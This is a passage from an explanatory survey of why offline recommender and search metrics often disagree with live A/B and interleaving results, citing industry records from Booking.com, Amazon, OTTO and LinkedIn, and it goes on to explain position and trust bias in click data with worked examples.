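One of their explanations is that a researcher's collection contains only a fraction of the papers that would suit that person. Suppose 50 papers would be useful and the user has downloaded one of them. A recommender that suggests ten of the other 49 scores zero offline, while the live user can click on all ten. This would not matter if it lowered every recommender's score equally. But people who find papers by keyword search, for example, build collections that favour recommenders based on words. (A later section covers experiments that fill in such missing data.)

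Part of the gap may instead come from how the two metrics are calculated. Docear sometimes found fewer than ten papers to recommend, and a shorter list is less likely to contain the hidden paper. If the citation method often produced short lists, this would lower its offline score but not its CTR, which counts only the recommendations that users saw.

Beel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the offline test could be right and CTR wrong. Two recommenders differ only in that one favours papers from reputable journals. Docear's users decide from the title whether to click, and titles in good journals look much like any others, so the two would get similar CTRs. People who keep or cite a paper have usually looked at it more closely, so testing against their collections could show which recommender is better. Beel and colleagues still prefer the live test, arguing that a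 recommender is of no use to people who do not accept its suggestions.

Offline and live rankings may also disagree because the people in the stored data differ from those in the live test. Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) excluded this cause in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* by using the same participants for both. The study concerned films and had about 100 participants, according to Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*. Stella and colleagues concluded that the offline ranking "clearly contradicts" the one from the participants' answers. Peska and Vojtas read the same results more mildly, as a similar order with some exceptions, but on either reading the rankings differed even though the participants were the same.

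### Attempts to correct the offline score

If accuracy leaves out something that users care about, researchers can measure that too. Maksai and colleagues computed 17 offline metrics covering accuracy, novelty, diversity (how much the recommended items differ), coverage (how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends) and serendipity (whether a suggestion is unexpected and useful). They then fitted a linear formula that uses these metrics to predict a recommender's click-through rate in each ten-minute interval.

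On the swissinfo data, predicting CTR from accuracy alone gave a typical error of 0.050 percentage points, worse than the 0.046 from assuming that CTR never changes. Using one metric each for accuracy, diversity, coverage and serendipity reduced the error to 0.020. On the French news site lepoint.fr, the same four kinds of metric gave an error of 0.024, compared with 0.100 for assuming a constant CTR.

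This is good evidence that accuracy leaves out something relevant to CTR, but weaker evidence that the formula can choose between recommenders. The best weights differed between sites and between recommenders, and Maksai and colleagues found no universal formula. They had to fit the weights to live data from a recommender before they could predict its later CTR. This method can help a company tune variants of a system it already runs, but it is little help in predicting whether a quite different system would do better.

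Peska and Vojtas tried the harder task of predicting live results across recommenders. They scored 800 variants on 18 offline metrics and tested 12 of them live. The choice of metric mattered a great deal, because even on a reduced set of seven metrics, 547 of the 800 variants had no other variant that was at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. They then fitted a formula to the live results. For cases left out of the fitting, its predictions had a Kendall's tau of 0.39 with the true CTRs. In a second live test, the formula's choices had a CTR of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the earlier winner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

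Kasalický and colleagues changed the accuracy metric in two ways. First, they gave less credit for correctly guessing popular items. Under their best setting, a correct guess gets about four times as much credit if the item is 100 times rarer (100^0.3 ≈ 4). Second, they had the recommender predict a hidden item only from the person's earlier choices, whereas the usual test also includes later ones.

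One study tested a new metric on five live services: a video-streaming site, a supplier of African goods, and shops selling liquor, pet products and fashion. Each service ran five versions of one recommendation method for 18 days. The version that scored highest on the new metric also performed best live in 34% of cases, compared with 13% for the ordinary metric and 20% expected from picking at random.

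These percentages correspond to 24 and 9 successes in 70 comparisons, because Kasalický and colleagues tested 14 lengths of recommendation list on each of the five services. Results for lists of nine and ten items on the same service are hardly independent, so the sample is closer to five than to 70. Kasalický and colleagues also chose the strength of the popularity penalty from 21 values after seeing which best matched the live results, which makes the new metric look better than it would on a sixth service. It is plausible that the new metric is an improvement, but it still misses the best of five versions two times out of three, so it is a poor basis for deciding what to launch.

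Their live measure was also flawed because it counted a recommendation as successful if the person opened a recommended item within ten minutes, even if they didn't reach it through the recommendation. Recommending a popular item therefore counted as a success even when the person would have opened it anyway. As a result, the experiment cannot show whether penalising popularity helps to find recommenders that change what people choose.

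### Identical recommenders with different scores

All these comparisons assume that the result with users is correct, but that result has errors of its own. NewsREEL, a research competition that connected researchers' recommenders to real news sites, made it possible to measure those errors. Each recommender had a tenth of a second to return up to six stories (*Benchmarking News Recommendations*). In *Random Performance Differences Between Online Recommender System Algorithms*, Gebremeskel and de Vries (2016) ran an A/A test there, comparing two copies of the same system. Any difference between the copies must come from something other than the algorithm.

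Both copies recommended the most recently read stories. Over 86 days in 2015, their click-through rates were 0.85% and 0.78%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gebremeskel and de Vries repeated the test in a second paper, *Recommender Systems Evaluations* (2016), over 70 days with about 850,000 requests. The copies scored 0.83% and 0.90%, with a p-value of 0.0005. This gap was as wide as the range among the four systems they ran, one of which picked at random from the last 100 stories read. Someone who checked the results every day after the first two weeks would have found one copy significantly better than the other on 27 days, almost half the time.

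More traffic would not necessarily have fixed this. A significance test is valid only if both copies receive comparable requests, and Gebremeskel and de Vries suspect that the competition's platform sent the two copies different mixes of users and news sites. The split was at least uneven in size, with about 450,000 requests going to one copy and 398,000 to the other. One copy's CTR was about 9% higher than the other's. An error of that size could not by itself produce the 30% advantage of citations at Docear or the 35% gain at swissinfo, though such errors probably vary in size from site to site.

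Low traffic seriously limits the travel agency study. The 12 recommenders that Peska and Vojtas tested received 928 clicks in total, or about 77 each, so chance alone could easily move a recommender's CTR by a fifth in either direction. Peska and Vojtas also found that ranking metrics such as NDCG correlated positively with CTR for new visitors but negatively for people who had viewed 16 or more tours. This reversal is only a hypothesis, because dividing the clicks among 12 recommenders and four groups of visitors leaves an average of 19 per combination, and the most experienced group clicked less than the newest one. If the reversal is real, it may be because experienced visitors want less obvious suggestions.

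Ranking recommenders by click-through rate (CTR) can also put the wrong one first, even when there are plenty of clicks. Jannach and Lerche cite a live test of recommendations for mobile games in which collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar users liked, attracted many clicks but did not increase sales. The largest increase in revenue came from recommending games similar to those a person already had.

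Each comparison also covers few systems. If offline scores had no connection with live results, the offline winner among three recommenders would come last one time in three by chance. The reversal at swissinfo is convincing mainly because it has a clear explanation that fits news sites, where everyone sees the same front page. It does not show how often offline rankings fail elsewhere. In a 2017 job recommendation competition that Peska and Vojtas describe, most of the invited teams did about as well live as they had offline. Estimating how often offline and live results disagree requires many comparisons made in the same way, and the companies that run large services are the ones with such records.

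## Company records of offline scores and live experiments

A company that tests its changes on live users accumulates records of each new model's offline score and live result. The two best-known sets of these records support opposite conclusions about whether offline scores predict live results. At Booking.com, an online travel agency, larger offline gains were not associated with larger business gains. At Amazon, the best offline metrics identified the better of two product search rankers 94% of the time.

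The Booking.com result comes from Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. They examined 23 cases in which the company had tested a new model against one already proven in an A/B test. They measured offline gain as the relative change in AUC for classifiers and in mean reciprocal rank for rankers, and live gain as the relative change in a business metric such as conversion. The correlation between the two was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*. For 23 pairs, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a modest one.

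At Amazon, Wang and colleagues compared 114 pairs of rankers by interleaving, over billions of searches. The winner of each pair was the ranker whose products customers bought more of. For the offline scores, they replayed about two million queries soon after customers typed them and computed 36 variants of common metrics. The best variants, forms of NDCG with purchases as labels, agreed with the live winner in 107 of the 114 pairs. Among the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference, they agreed in 98, or 97%.

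The 95% confidence interval for the 94% figure runs from 88% to 97%, assuming the pairs are independent. But the pairs came from only 113 rankers, each appearing in two pairs on average, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

| | Booking.com | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 23 | 114 |
| Models compared | Classifiers and rankers from many parts of the site | Rankers for product search |
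| Offline metric | AUC or mean reciprocal rank | NDCG and a simpler metric without a position discount |
| Live test | A/B test | Interleaving |
| Live outcome | Conversion or another business metric | Units purchased |
| Measure of agreement | Correlation between sizes of gains | Share of pairs with the same winner |
| Result | −0.1 | 94% |

### Why the two records disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the last two rows of the table measure different things. Amazon's figure measures whether offline and live results agree in direction, while Booking.com's measures whether the sizes of the changes are correlated. These can differ widely when a company pools results from different products. Suppose a hotel ranker improves by 1% offline and raises bookings by 0.6%, a classifier for family trips improves by 3% and raises them by 0.3%, and a model that picks out hotel reviews improves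 by 6% and raises them by 0.1%. The offline metric gets the direction right every time, yet the correlation is about −0.97, because the same offline gain produces a different rise in bookings in each product. Booking.com's 23 pairs also mix products. This can't be the whole explanation, since Bernardi and colleagues also report that some better models brought no business gain.

The models also differ in how directly they affect sales. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), in *Learning to Match*, describe a Booking.com model that predicts whether a visitor is planning a family trip. If the model predicts a family trip, the site reminds the visitor to enter the number of children, because many parents forget and find out late that the property has no room for their children. A more accurate prediction leads to more bookings only if the reminder works. An Amazon ranker, in contrast, directly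 determines which products people see first. Some of Booking.com's labels are also incomplete. For instance, the company knows whether visitors will make a special request only if they book, but the model makes a prediction for every visitor.

Evidence from advertising supports this explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024), offline metrics tracked revenue more closely at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage, where several channels supply candidate advertisements. Improving one channel has little effect on revenue if most of the advertisements people see come from the others.

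A third difference is that Amazon used purchases both as the offline label and as the live outcome. The offline score measured which ranker would have put recently bought products nearer the top, and the live test measured which ranker's products people then bought. Using purchases for both makes the two results more likely to agree than if the offline labels came from another source. The design is still sensible for a shop, and purchases are a clearer sign of success than measures such as the number of searches, which can rise when a search engine gets worse.

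In Amazon's data, agreement between offline metrics and live results depended heavily on the label. Wang and colleagues also tried labels based on the probability of purchase, corrected for a product's position on the page, and the metrics then agreed with the live winner in only 66% to 78% of the 101 significant pairs. One plausible reason is how NDCG weights searches. With raw purchase labels, it counts only searches that ended in a purchase, and those searches also decide the live result. With probabilities as labels, a search that rarely leads to a purchase can count as much as one that often does. The lower agreement is therefore poor evidence that correcting for position makes labels worse at measuring what shoppers want.

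The choice of label also affected the offline ranking of systems. Kendall's tau between NDCG with raw purchases and one version with corrected probabilities was 0.36, so they agreed on the order of about two-thirds of all pairs of rankers. Yet under both metrics, at least 99% of the 6,328 pairs differed by a statistically significant amount. With two million queries, almost any offline difference is significant, even if it favors the worse ranker.

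### Web search with labels from judges

A 2010 experiment by Radlinski and Craswell on a large web search engine offers a small check on whether shared purchases alone explain Amazon's result. If they do, agreement should vanish when the labels come from people who took no part in the live test. In this experiment, paid judges supplied the labels, and users' clicks decided the interleaving. It compared five pairs of rankers that the engine's developers had produced in their normal work.

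| Comparison | NDCG gain, in points out of 100 | Interleaving lead, in percentage points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker A to ranker B | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Ranker B to ranker C | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Ranker A to ranker C | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Change for rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Small change of settings | 0.01 | −0.4 |

Offline and live results agreed in direction in four of the five comparisons, and the sizes of the differences had a correlation of 0.88. So the two can agree even when the labels come from a different source. But with only five points, the correlation is very uncertain (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.99). The points are also not independent, because the NDCG gain from A to C is the sum of the gains from A to B and from B to C.

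The exception is the smallest change, which showed no significant difference in NDCG but a significant loss in interleaving. A reliable NDCG result took about 5,000 judged queries for the three larger changes and more than 10,000 for the two smaller ones. With 50 to 200 queries, a common size for academic test collections, the better ranker had the higher NDCG in only 50% to 90% of samples. Some reported conflicts between offline and live results may therefore come from errors in the offline score.

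### Interleaving and small differences

Amazon and the web search experiment both used interleaving, which is easier for an offline metric to match than an A/B test because interleaving and offline metrics both compare only rankings. At Airbnb, interleaving and A/B tests agreed on direction for 82% of rankers. If the same were true at Amazon, and interleaving's disagreements with A/B tests were unrelated to its disagreements with NDCG, NDCG would match Amazon's A/B tests about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for interleaving. This is a rough estimate because some of Airbnb's disagreements must come from noise in the A/B tests themselves.

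In *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski found that how well interleaving agrees with A/B tests depends on how it credits clicks. They used 38 live experiments with over 3 billion clicks to adjust the credit rules to predict A/B test results. Agreement improved by up to 22%, and errors fell by more than half. These figures imply that the unadjusted method disagreed with the A/B metrics in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. The adjusted version still needed only a tenth to a hundredth of the data of an A/B test.

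The size of the live differences matters at least as much as the type of test. At Amazon, 13 pairs had no significant live difference, and the best metrics were right on 9 of them, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Most of Amazon's pairs were easy cases, in which a sensitive method and an enormous amount of data revealed a significant live difference.

Booking.com's A/B tests probably had much more noise relative to the effects they measured, and noise weakens a correlation. Suppose the true gains of new models have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A true correlation of 0.6 between offline and live gains would then appear as about 0.22, which lies inside Booking.com's confidence interval. A narrow range of offline gains also weakens a correlation. A company that tests only models with decent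 offline scores never sees the wide differences that would make a link visible.

Offline metrics can also mislead when the systems being compared are of different types. The offline leads that disappeared in the academic comparisons were mostly between unlike methods, such as recommending popular stories and following a reader's recent clicks. Judging by the records so far, offline metrics seem to work best for systems of the same type that differ clearly in quality, although nobody has tested this by varying the type of system and the size of the difference separately.

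### Booking.com's explanations

Bernardi and colleagues give four reasons why a better model may bring no business gain. The first, which they call value saturation, is that a product already delivers nearly all the benefit it can. For example, if almost every family already gets the reminder about children, a better classifier can add few bookings.

Segment saturation concerns the number of people a new model affects. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019), a set of slides explaining the paper, gives an example in which the current model is right for 80% of users. The new model corrects half of those errors and makes new errors for 5% of users. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the two models disagree about only 15% of users, so the other 85% see the same site as before.

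Detecting a small gain in accuracy can require a very large experiment. Suppose 3% of visitors book, and a correct prediction makes a visitor 2% more likely to do so. If a new model is right for 5 more visitors in every 100, total bookings rise by 0.1%. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting this takes about 500 million visitors in each group. Booking.com therefore compares only users for whom the models disagree. In this example, that reduces the requirement to about 12 million such users per group, but finding them still takes almost 80 million visitors. As the current model improves, the next one can correct predictions for fewer users.

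A model can also become too good at predicting a proxy metric. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the extra choice seems to have put them off, and conversion fell. Of the four reasons, only this one would make a better offline score predictably harmful, because the model's recommendations would draw more clicks but fewer bookings as it improved.

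The last reason is that very accurate predictions can unsettle people, which Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with a recommender of travel destinations. This may well happen, but there is less evidence for it than for the other three reasons, and it's hard to tell an unsettled visitor from an uninterested one.

Speed is a separate cause, which offline metrics don't measure. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate model that would raise conversion by 0.4% at the same speed would therefore reduce it by 0.1% if it slowed the site that much. The company separates the two effects by adding a third group of users, for whom the site does not run the model. Comparing them with users for whom the site runs the model but ignores its output measures the effect of the delay. Interleaving can't detect this effect, because the page has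 to wait for both rankers before showing the mixed list. This is another reason to expect closer agreement at Amazon.

### Learning what an offline gain is worth

If the value of an offline gain differs between products, a company can try to measure it for each product separately. Airbnb, which uses bookings as both its offline labels and its live outcome, has a rule of thumb for this. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes an NDCG gain of 0.3% as promising for a significant increase in bookings. Even this small gain is not trivial to reach, since making the previous model 50% larger raised NDCG by only 0.05% to 0.1%.

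The German online shop OTTO measured the relationship with a purpose-built experiment. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one recommender to predict both clicks and orders. The part of its training objective that matters here is

loss = π × (error on clicks) + (1 − π) × (error on orders)

where the weight π varied at random during training and the model received it as an input. Afterwards, the team could set π by hand and get recommendations that favoured clicks or orders, without training or running a second model. For two weeks in 2024, they gave five random groups of users five different settings, with about 5.3 million impressions per group.

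They compared three offline metrics with live results. Recall at 20 was the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20. Order density was the share of those correctly predicted items that the user then ordered. The third metric was the product of the first two.

| Offline metric, raised by 1% | Live outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
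| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Product of the two | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall at 20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

The first and last rows show why one metric isn't enough. Higher recall brought more clicks, but each click was slightly less likely to lead to an order. Orders still rose by roughly 0.7% for each 1% increase in recall. The offline results here predict the size of the live gain fairly well, at least for clicks, unlike those for Booking.com's mixed set of models.

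These results apply to a narrow set of changes. Across all five settings, recall rises as order density falls, so the experiment can't show what would happen if both rose together, as one would hope with a better model. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are based on 26.5 million impressions that came from only five settings and often from the same people. For systems with a single objective, Wilm and Normann suggest adding an artificial one that pushes the model towards recommending everything equally. This creates the wide range of quality that ordinary company records lack, but some users see worse recommendations.

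The relationship between offline gains and live results can also change from one day to the next. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, an automated system at the e-commerce company Shopee that adjusts the weights in a ranking formula every few hours. Its main offline metric measures how much predicted sales value influences the order of items, relative to other factors such as advertising. In one early round, this influence rose by 18.2% offline, while the value of goods sold fell by 3.6%. Five rounds later, it rose by 41.6% offline, and the value of goods sold rose by 9.2%.

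Sortify is designed to learn from such errors. It uses a linear formula to convert offline gains into expected live gains, with separate values for each business metric. After every round, it corrects a fifth of the remaining error, and a language model can make further adjustments. If the true relationship between offline and live gains stayed constant, seven rounds of the routine correction would remove about 80% of an initial error.

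The improvement from −3.6% to +9.2% is weak evidence that this worked, because the last round ran in the early morning and covered only about 12,000 impressions. Even if 3% of those impressions had led to an order, there would have been about 360 orders, and two identical systems with 360 orders each would often differ by 7%. Cheng and colleagues say that the result needs checking at a busier time.

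A second market provides better evidence. The first 11 rounds there reduced sales value by 2.4% on average, although the system had met its offline targets in the first of them. After 12 more rounds with a narrower search, the team froze the only settings that had raised both sales value and advertising revenue. The best result from many short, noisy rounds usually looks worse when retested, but in a new seven-day A/B test these settings raised sales value by 4.1% and advertising revenue by 3.6%. The offline metric helped generate candidates, but the team needed live tests to find one worth launching.

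Sortify's results also show that an offline gain can carry over to one live outcome while another gets worse. In three consecutive rounds in the first market, sales value rose by 0.2% to 1.9% and advertising revenue fell by 6% to 9%. Whether the offline metric predicted the live results in those rounds depends on which outcome the company cares about.

### Errors between the test and the live system

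Offline and live results can also differ because the live model doesn't behave exactly like the one tested offline. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranker for the posts on LinkedIn's home page. The team recomputed the model's scores offline for real sessions and compared them with the scores the live system had produced, which should have been the same. Where the scores differed, the team found numerous bugs, and fixing them narrowed the gap between offline and live results.

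Many of the bugs concerned the model's inputs. LinkedIn's older rankers used the same code in training and live use to prepare data such as the number of likes. The new ranker ran on different software, so the team had to rebuild this step, and the offline and live versions did not always give the same values. Such errors lower live performance without affecting the offline score.

Two other problems made the offline score too high. To save computing, LinkedIn trains on only a tenth of the posts that got no click. Hertel and colleagues found that testing on such a reduced set inflates AUC and weakens its link with live results, so they test on all posts. The second problem was that the model could use what a person did with one post in the training data to predict what they would do with the next. Someone who reads one post for a long time is likely to linger on others in the same session,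 but LinkedIn ranks a page of posts before the person has seen any of them. Shuffling the posts within each session solved this.

After these corrections, the new ranker increased time spent by 2.1% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.5% in A/B tests. Feeding certain data into the model at an earlier stage raised offline AUC by 0.04%, but the main metrics showed no difference in a live test.

In an earlier project, LinkedIn trained a language model to read a description of each post and predict whether the member would click. Early offline results were promising, but the model never beat the existing ranker with live users. It did well on posts from strangers and poorly on posts from a member's own network. Fixing bugs could not solve this, because the strength of a relationship is hard to express in a text prompt. An average offline score can hide such a weakness, and separate scores for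 the two kinds of post might have revealed it before the live test.

### Publication bias

The LinkedIn failure is on record only because the team mentioned it in a paper about the system that succeeded. Most company papers describe a launch, and a company rarely launches a system that did worse in its A/B test. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018), for example, charts rising NDCG next to rising bookings for a series of launched models. The paper acknowledges that failures "outnumber the successful ones", as quoted in a blog summary, *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019). It also reports that the team's first launched neural network left bookings unchanged.

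Publishing only successful results can make a poor metric look perfect. Suppose 100 new rankers beat the current one offline, 25 of them also win their live test, and the company publishes only those 25. Readers see a live gain after every offline gain, while the true rate is one in four. Success rates that low are realistic. Booking.com has run about 150,000 experiments since 2005, and fewer than 25% succeeded, according to InfoQ (2026), though that count covers all kinds of changes, not just new models.

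Academic comparisons may have the opposite bias, since a surprising conflict between offline and user results makes a better paper than agreement does. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, found that in most published comparisons of offline results with field tests or user studies, the model that was most accurate offline was not the best with users. They conclude that each company has to check whether its own offline metrics predict results with users. That advice holds whichever bias is stronger, but neither their count nor the many successes in launch papers can show how often offline metrics fail in general.

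Commercial secrecy also limits what companies publish. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* reports how closely revenue followed the offline metrics, but it rescales the revenue figures. The rescaling preserves the correlations but hides how much revenue an offline gain was worth.

The records from Booking.com and Amazon are more informative than a collection of launch papers because they include models that failed in live tests. However, they give little information about models that did badly offline. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their 114 pairs to try to account for how the pairs were selected, but those samples could not include rankers that never reached a live test. A company could find out what it is missing by running a small interleaving test on a few rankers that scored badly offline.

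## Position bias in click data

Most of the offline scores in the company records use clicks or purchases as labels, and people can click only on items they notice. Items placed higher get more clicks regardless of their relevance, an effect called position bias, so a click log reflects the ranking in use at the time as well as what people wanted.

Click rates fall steeply down a results page. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) reports click rates of 42% for the first result, 16% for the second and 4% for the tenth, in simulated clicks that closely match real logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The drop alone doesn't prove position bias, because a good search engine puts the most relevant results first, and those would attract the most clicks in any order. To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, researchers have to show the same results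 in a different order.

### Experiments that changed the order

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. In the first phase, 29 students saw Google's normal results. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more.

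The second phase, with usable recordings from 16 students, tested why. Six saw normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected that results had been rearranged. Judges separately ordered the results by how promising their summaries looked.

With the normal order, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first in 19 of 20 cases when the judges preferred it. When the judges preferred the second, students chose it in only 2 of 7 cases. With the order swapped, students chose the better result in 15 of 16 cases when it was first and 7 of 17 when it was second. If position had no influence, they would choose the better result equally often in either place. These are few cases from few people, but the two groups show the same pattern. Joachims and colleagues call the effect trust bias, since the students had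 seen both results and still favoured the one that Google seemed to recommend.

Relevance also affected clicks. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03 when the results were reversed. It would have stayed at 2.66 if position alone decided clicks, and moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten results (11 − 2.66) if students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared. The actual shift was about a quarter of that, so position seems to have influenced clicks more than relevance did, though this is a rough calculation because students typed their own queries.

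An experiment of this size can reveal the bias but not its exact form. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, describe a much larger experiment on a major search engine, which swapped neighbouring results for some users. They compared four explanations of the clicks: position has no effect; some people click the top result regardless; attention fades down the page; or people read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result, which is called the cascade model.

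The cascade model has a simple formula. Let an item's appeal be the chance that someone who sees it clicks on it. Then

chance of a click on item *i* = appeal(*i*) × (1 − appeal(1)) × … × (1 − appeal(*i* − 1))

If the first item has an appeal of 0.3 and the second 0.4, 70% of people go on to the second item, and 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all people click it.

The cascade model explained the clicks best overall. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reports that the experiment used over 100,000 data sets and that fading attention did barely better than assuming no bias. But the cascade model's advantage came from the top of the page, and from the fourth result down it did worse than assuming no bias. Craswell and Taylor attribute this to position mattering little at lower ranks, where clicks are rare and variable. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* suggests another explanation, that the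 cascade model suits searches for a particular website, which usually appears near the top, but fails when people want several pages.

### The examination model

Most corrections for position bias nevertheless start from fading attention, perhaps because it needs only one number per position. This is the examination model, also known as the position-based model:

chance of a click = chance that people look at the position × appeal of the item

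Suppose a search engine shows item A first and item B second, and that every user looks at the first position and half of them look at the second.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that people look at it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Appeal once seen | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clicks per showing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Clicks per showing ÷ chance of looking | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A gets more clicks, although people who see both items like B better. Weighting each click by 1 divided by the chance that a user looks at that position restores the right order. After 1,000 showings, A's 300 clicks count as 300 and B's 200 count as 400. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why this gives the right answer on average, if the model holds and the chances are correct. However, the weighting adds noise. If only one person in 50 looks at a position, a single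 accidental click there counts as 50.

### How raw clicks reward copying the old ranker

Suppose a team builds a new ranker that puts B first and A second. The team tests both orders on the old logs using DCG, with clicks per showing as the grades.

| | Old order (A, B) | New order (B, A) |
|---|---|---|
| DCG from raw clicks | 0.30 + 0.20/1.58 = 0.43 | 0.20 + 0.30/1.58 = 0.39 |
| DCG from corrected clicks | 0.30 + 0.40/1.58 = 0.55 | 0.40 + 0.30/1.58 = 0.59 |
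| Clicks per search if live | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 |

When raw clicks are used as labels, the new ranker scores 9% lower than the old one, but it would get 10% more clicks live. A team that relied on the offline score would reject it without a live test. More data would not help, because the error comes from the labels, not from chance. A ranker that copies the old order gets a perfect NDCG of 1 on this test, so no ranker can beat it. Raw clicks would put B ahead of A only if B's appeal were above 0.6, twice A's.

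Position bias can also make a poor method of interpreting clicks look accurate. Joachims and colleagues tested the rule that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. They calculated that this rule would match the judges' preferences 62.4% of the time even if every user clicked the first result regardless of its relevance, because Google had usually ranked the better result higher.

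A safer rule uses only clicks that go against the displayed order. If someone clicks the third result and not the second, the third is probably better, since most people have looked at the second on the way down. These preferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time on normal pages and 83% on pages with the results reversed, while two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how often people look at each position, but it can never favour the first result over a lower one.

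### Estimating how often people look

Companies can't track the eyes of millions of users, so they use clicks to estimate how likely people are to look at each position. They usually compare clicks on the same item in different positions. If an item gets 0.40 clicks per showing in first place and 0.20 in second, and its appeal is the same in both, people must look at the second position half as often as the first.

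The cleanest way to get such comparisons is to move items at random. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a randomisation programme at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. Randomising shows some users a worse order, but swapping only neighbouring items limits the harm. The ratios between neighbouring positions can then be multiplied to compare positions further apart. If people look at position 2 half as often as position 1, and at position 3 four-fifths as often as position 2, they look at position 3 only 40% as often as position 1 (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4).

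A company can also estimate position bias from its past A/B tests, where different rankers will have put the same item in different positions for the same query. This requires no new experiment on users, but the changes in position aren't random. If a shop moves umbrellas to the top on rainy days, some of their extra clicks come from the rain, and an analyst who attributes them all to position will overestimate the bias.

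The third way is to fit a model that estimates position effects and appeal together. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses the two-tower model, a type popular in industry. One neural network scores an item from its features, another scores its position, and the sum of the two scores determines the predicted chance of a click. After training, the company ranks items with the first network alone.

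A fitted model can fail because different combinations of appeal and attention can produce the same clicks. If item B always appears second and gets 0.20 clicks per showing, its appeal could be 0.4 with half of people looking, 0.25 with 80% looking, or 0.2 with everyone looking. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that ruling out this ambiguity requires all the positions to be linked in one connected chain, either by items that have appeared in more than one position or by sufficiently similar items shown in different positions. Similar items become rarer as a model uses more features.

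A model can predict clicks well without separating position from appeal. *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search* (Guo, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared two models on 8.8 million searches. One assumed that people look at every result, so it had no position bias. The other extended the cascade model by letting people return to the page after a click. The second model gave only about 8% more probability to the clicks in a typical test search, and both did far better than a model that gave every result the same chance of a click. A likely reason for the small difference is that results rarely change position in ordinary logs, so a model can treat the effect of a high position as part of an item's appeal and still predict well.

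### Where the examination model fails

Trust bias is a problem for the examination model because it affects what people do after they look at a result. Glick and colleagues find that rank raises clicks partly through attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation rather than the individual website's. Suppose 10% of people click whatever comes first. A worthless item in first place then gets 0.10 clicks per showing, and dividing by an examination probability of 1 leaves it at 0.10. Corrections for trust therefore subtract the clicks that trust alone would produce before dividing, which requires estimating another quantity for each position.

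Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that existing methods mainly correct position bias and can't measure how much bias remains. Their method measures how much information about the biases leaks into the relevance estimates and penalises this leakage during training. It improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially where position and trust bias interacted strongly. These gains are promising, but they were also measured offline.

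The chance that a user looks at a result also depends on the other results. Under the cascade model, 70% of people reach the second position if the first item has an appeal of 0.3, but only 20% do if its appeal is 0.8, so a single number for position 2 would not fit both pages. For advertisements on search pages, *User browsing models* attributes much of the link between earlier and later clicks to relevance rather than attention. For instance, someone who has just clicked one advertisement may be ready to buy and so find the next one relevant too.

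Position bias also depends on layout. In a Google paper, *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues argue that models that assume a fixed effect for each position or a fixed reading order hardly apply to modern interfaces. A grid of products has no single reading order, and a large picture can draw the eye to a low position. A model can include the device and the size of each item, but it then needs more varied data. Ten positions, two devices and three sizes make 60 combinations, and similar items have to appear in enough of them to connect them all.

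The last difficulty comes from the logging policy, the system that was live when the data were recorded. In earlier simulations, two-tower models performed worse as the logging policy got better at putting relevant items first. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that a good logging policy does no harm by itself if the model can describe users' behaviour exactly and the data connect the positions. The model suffers when its errors are related to where the policy placed items.

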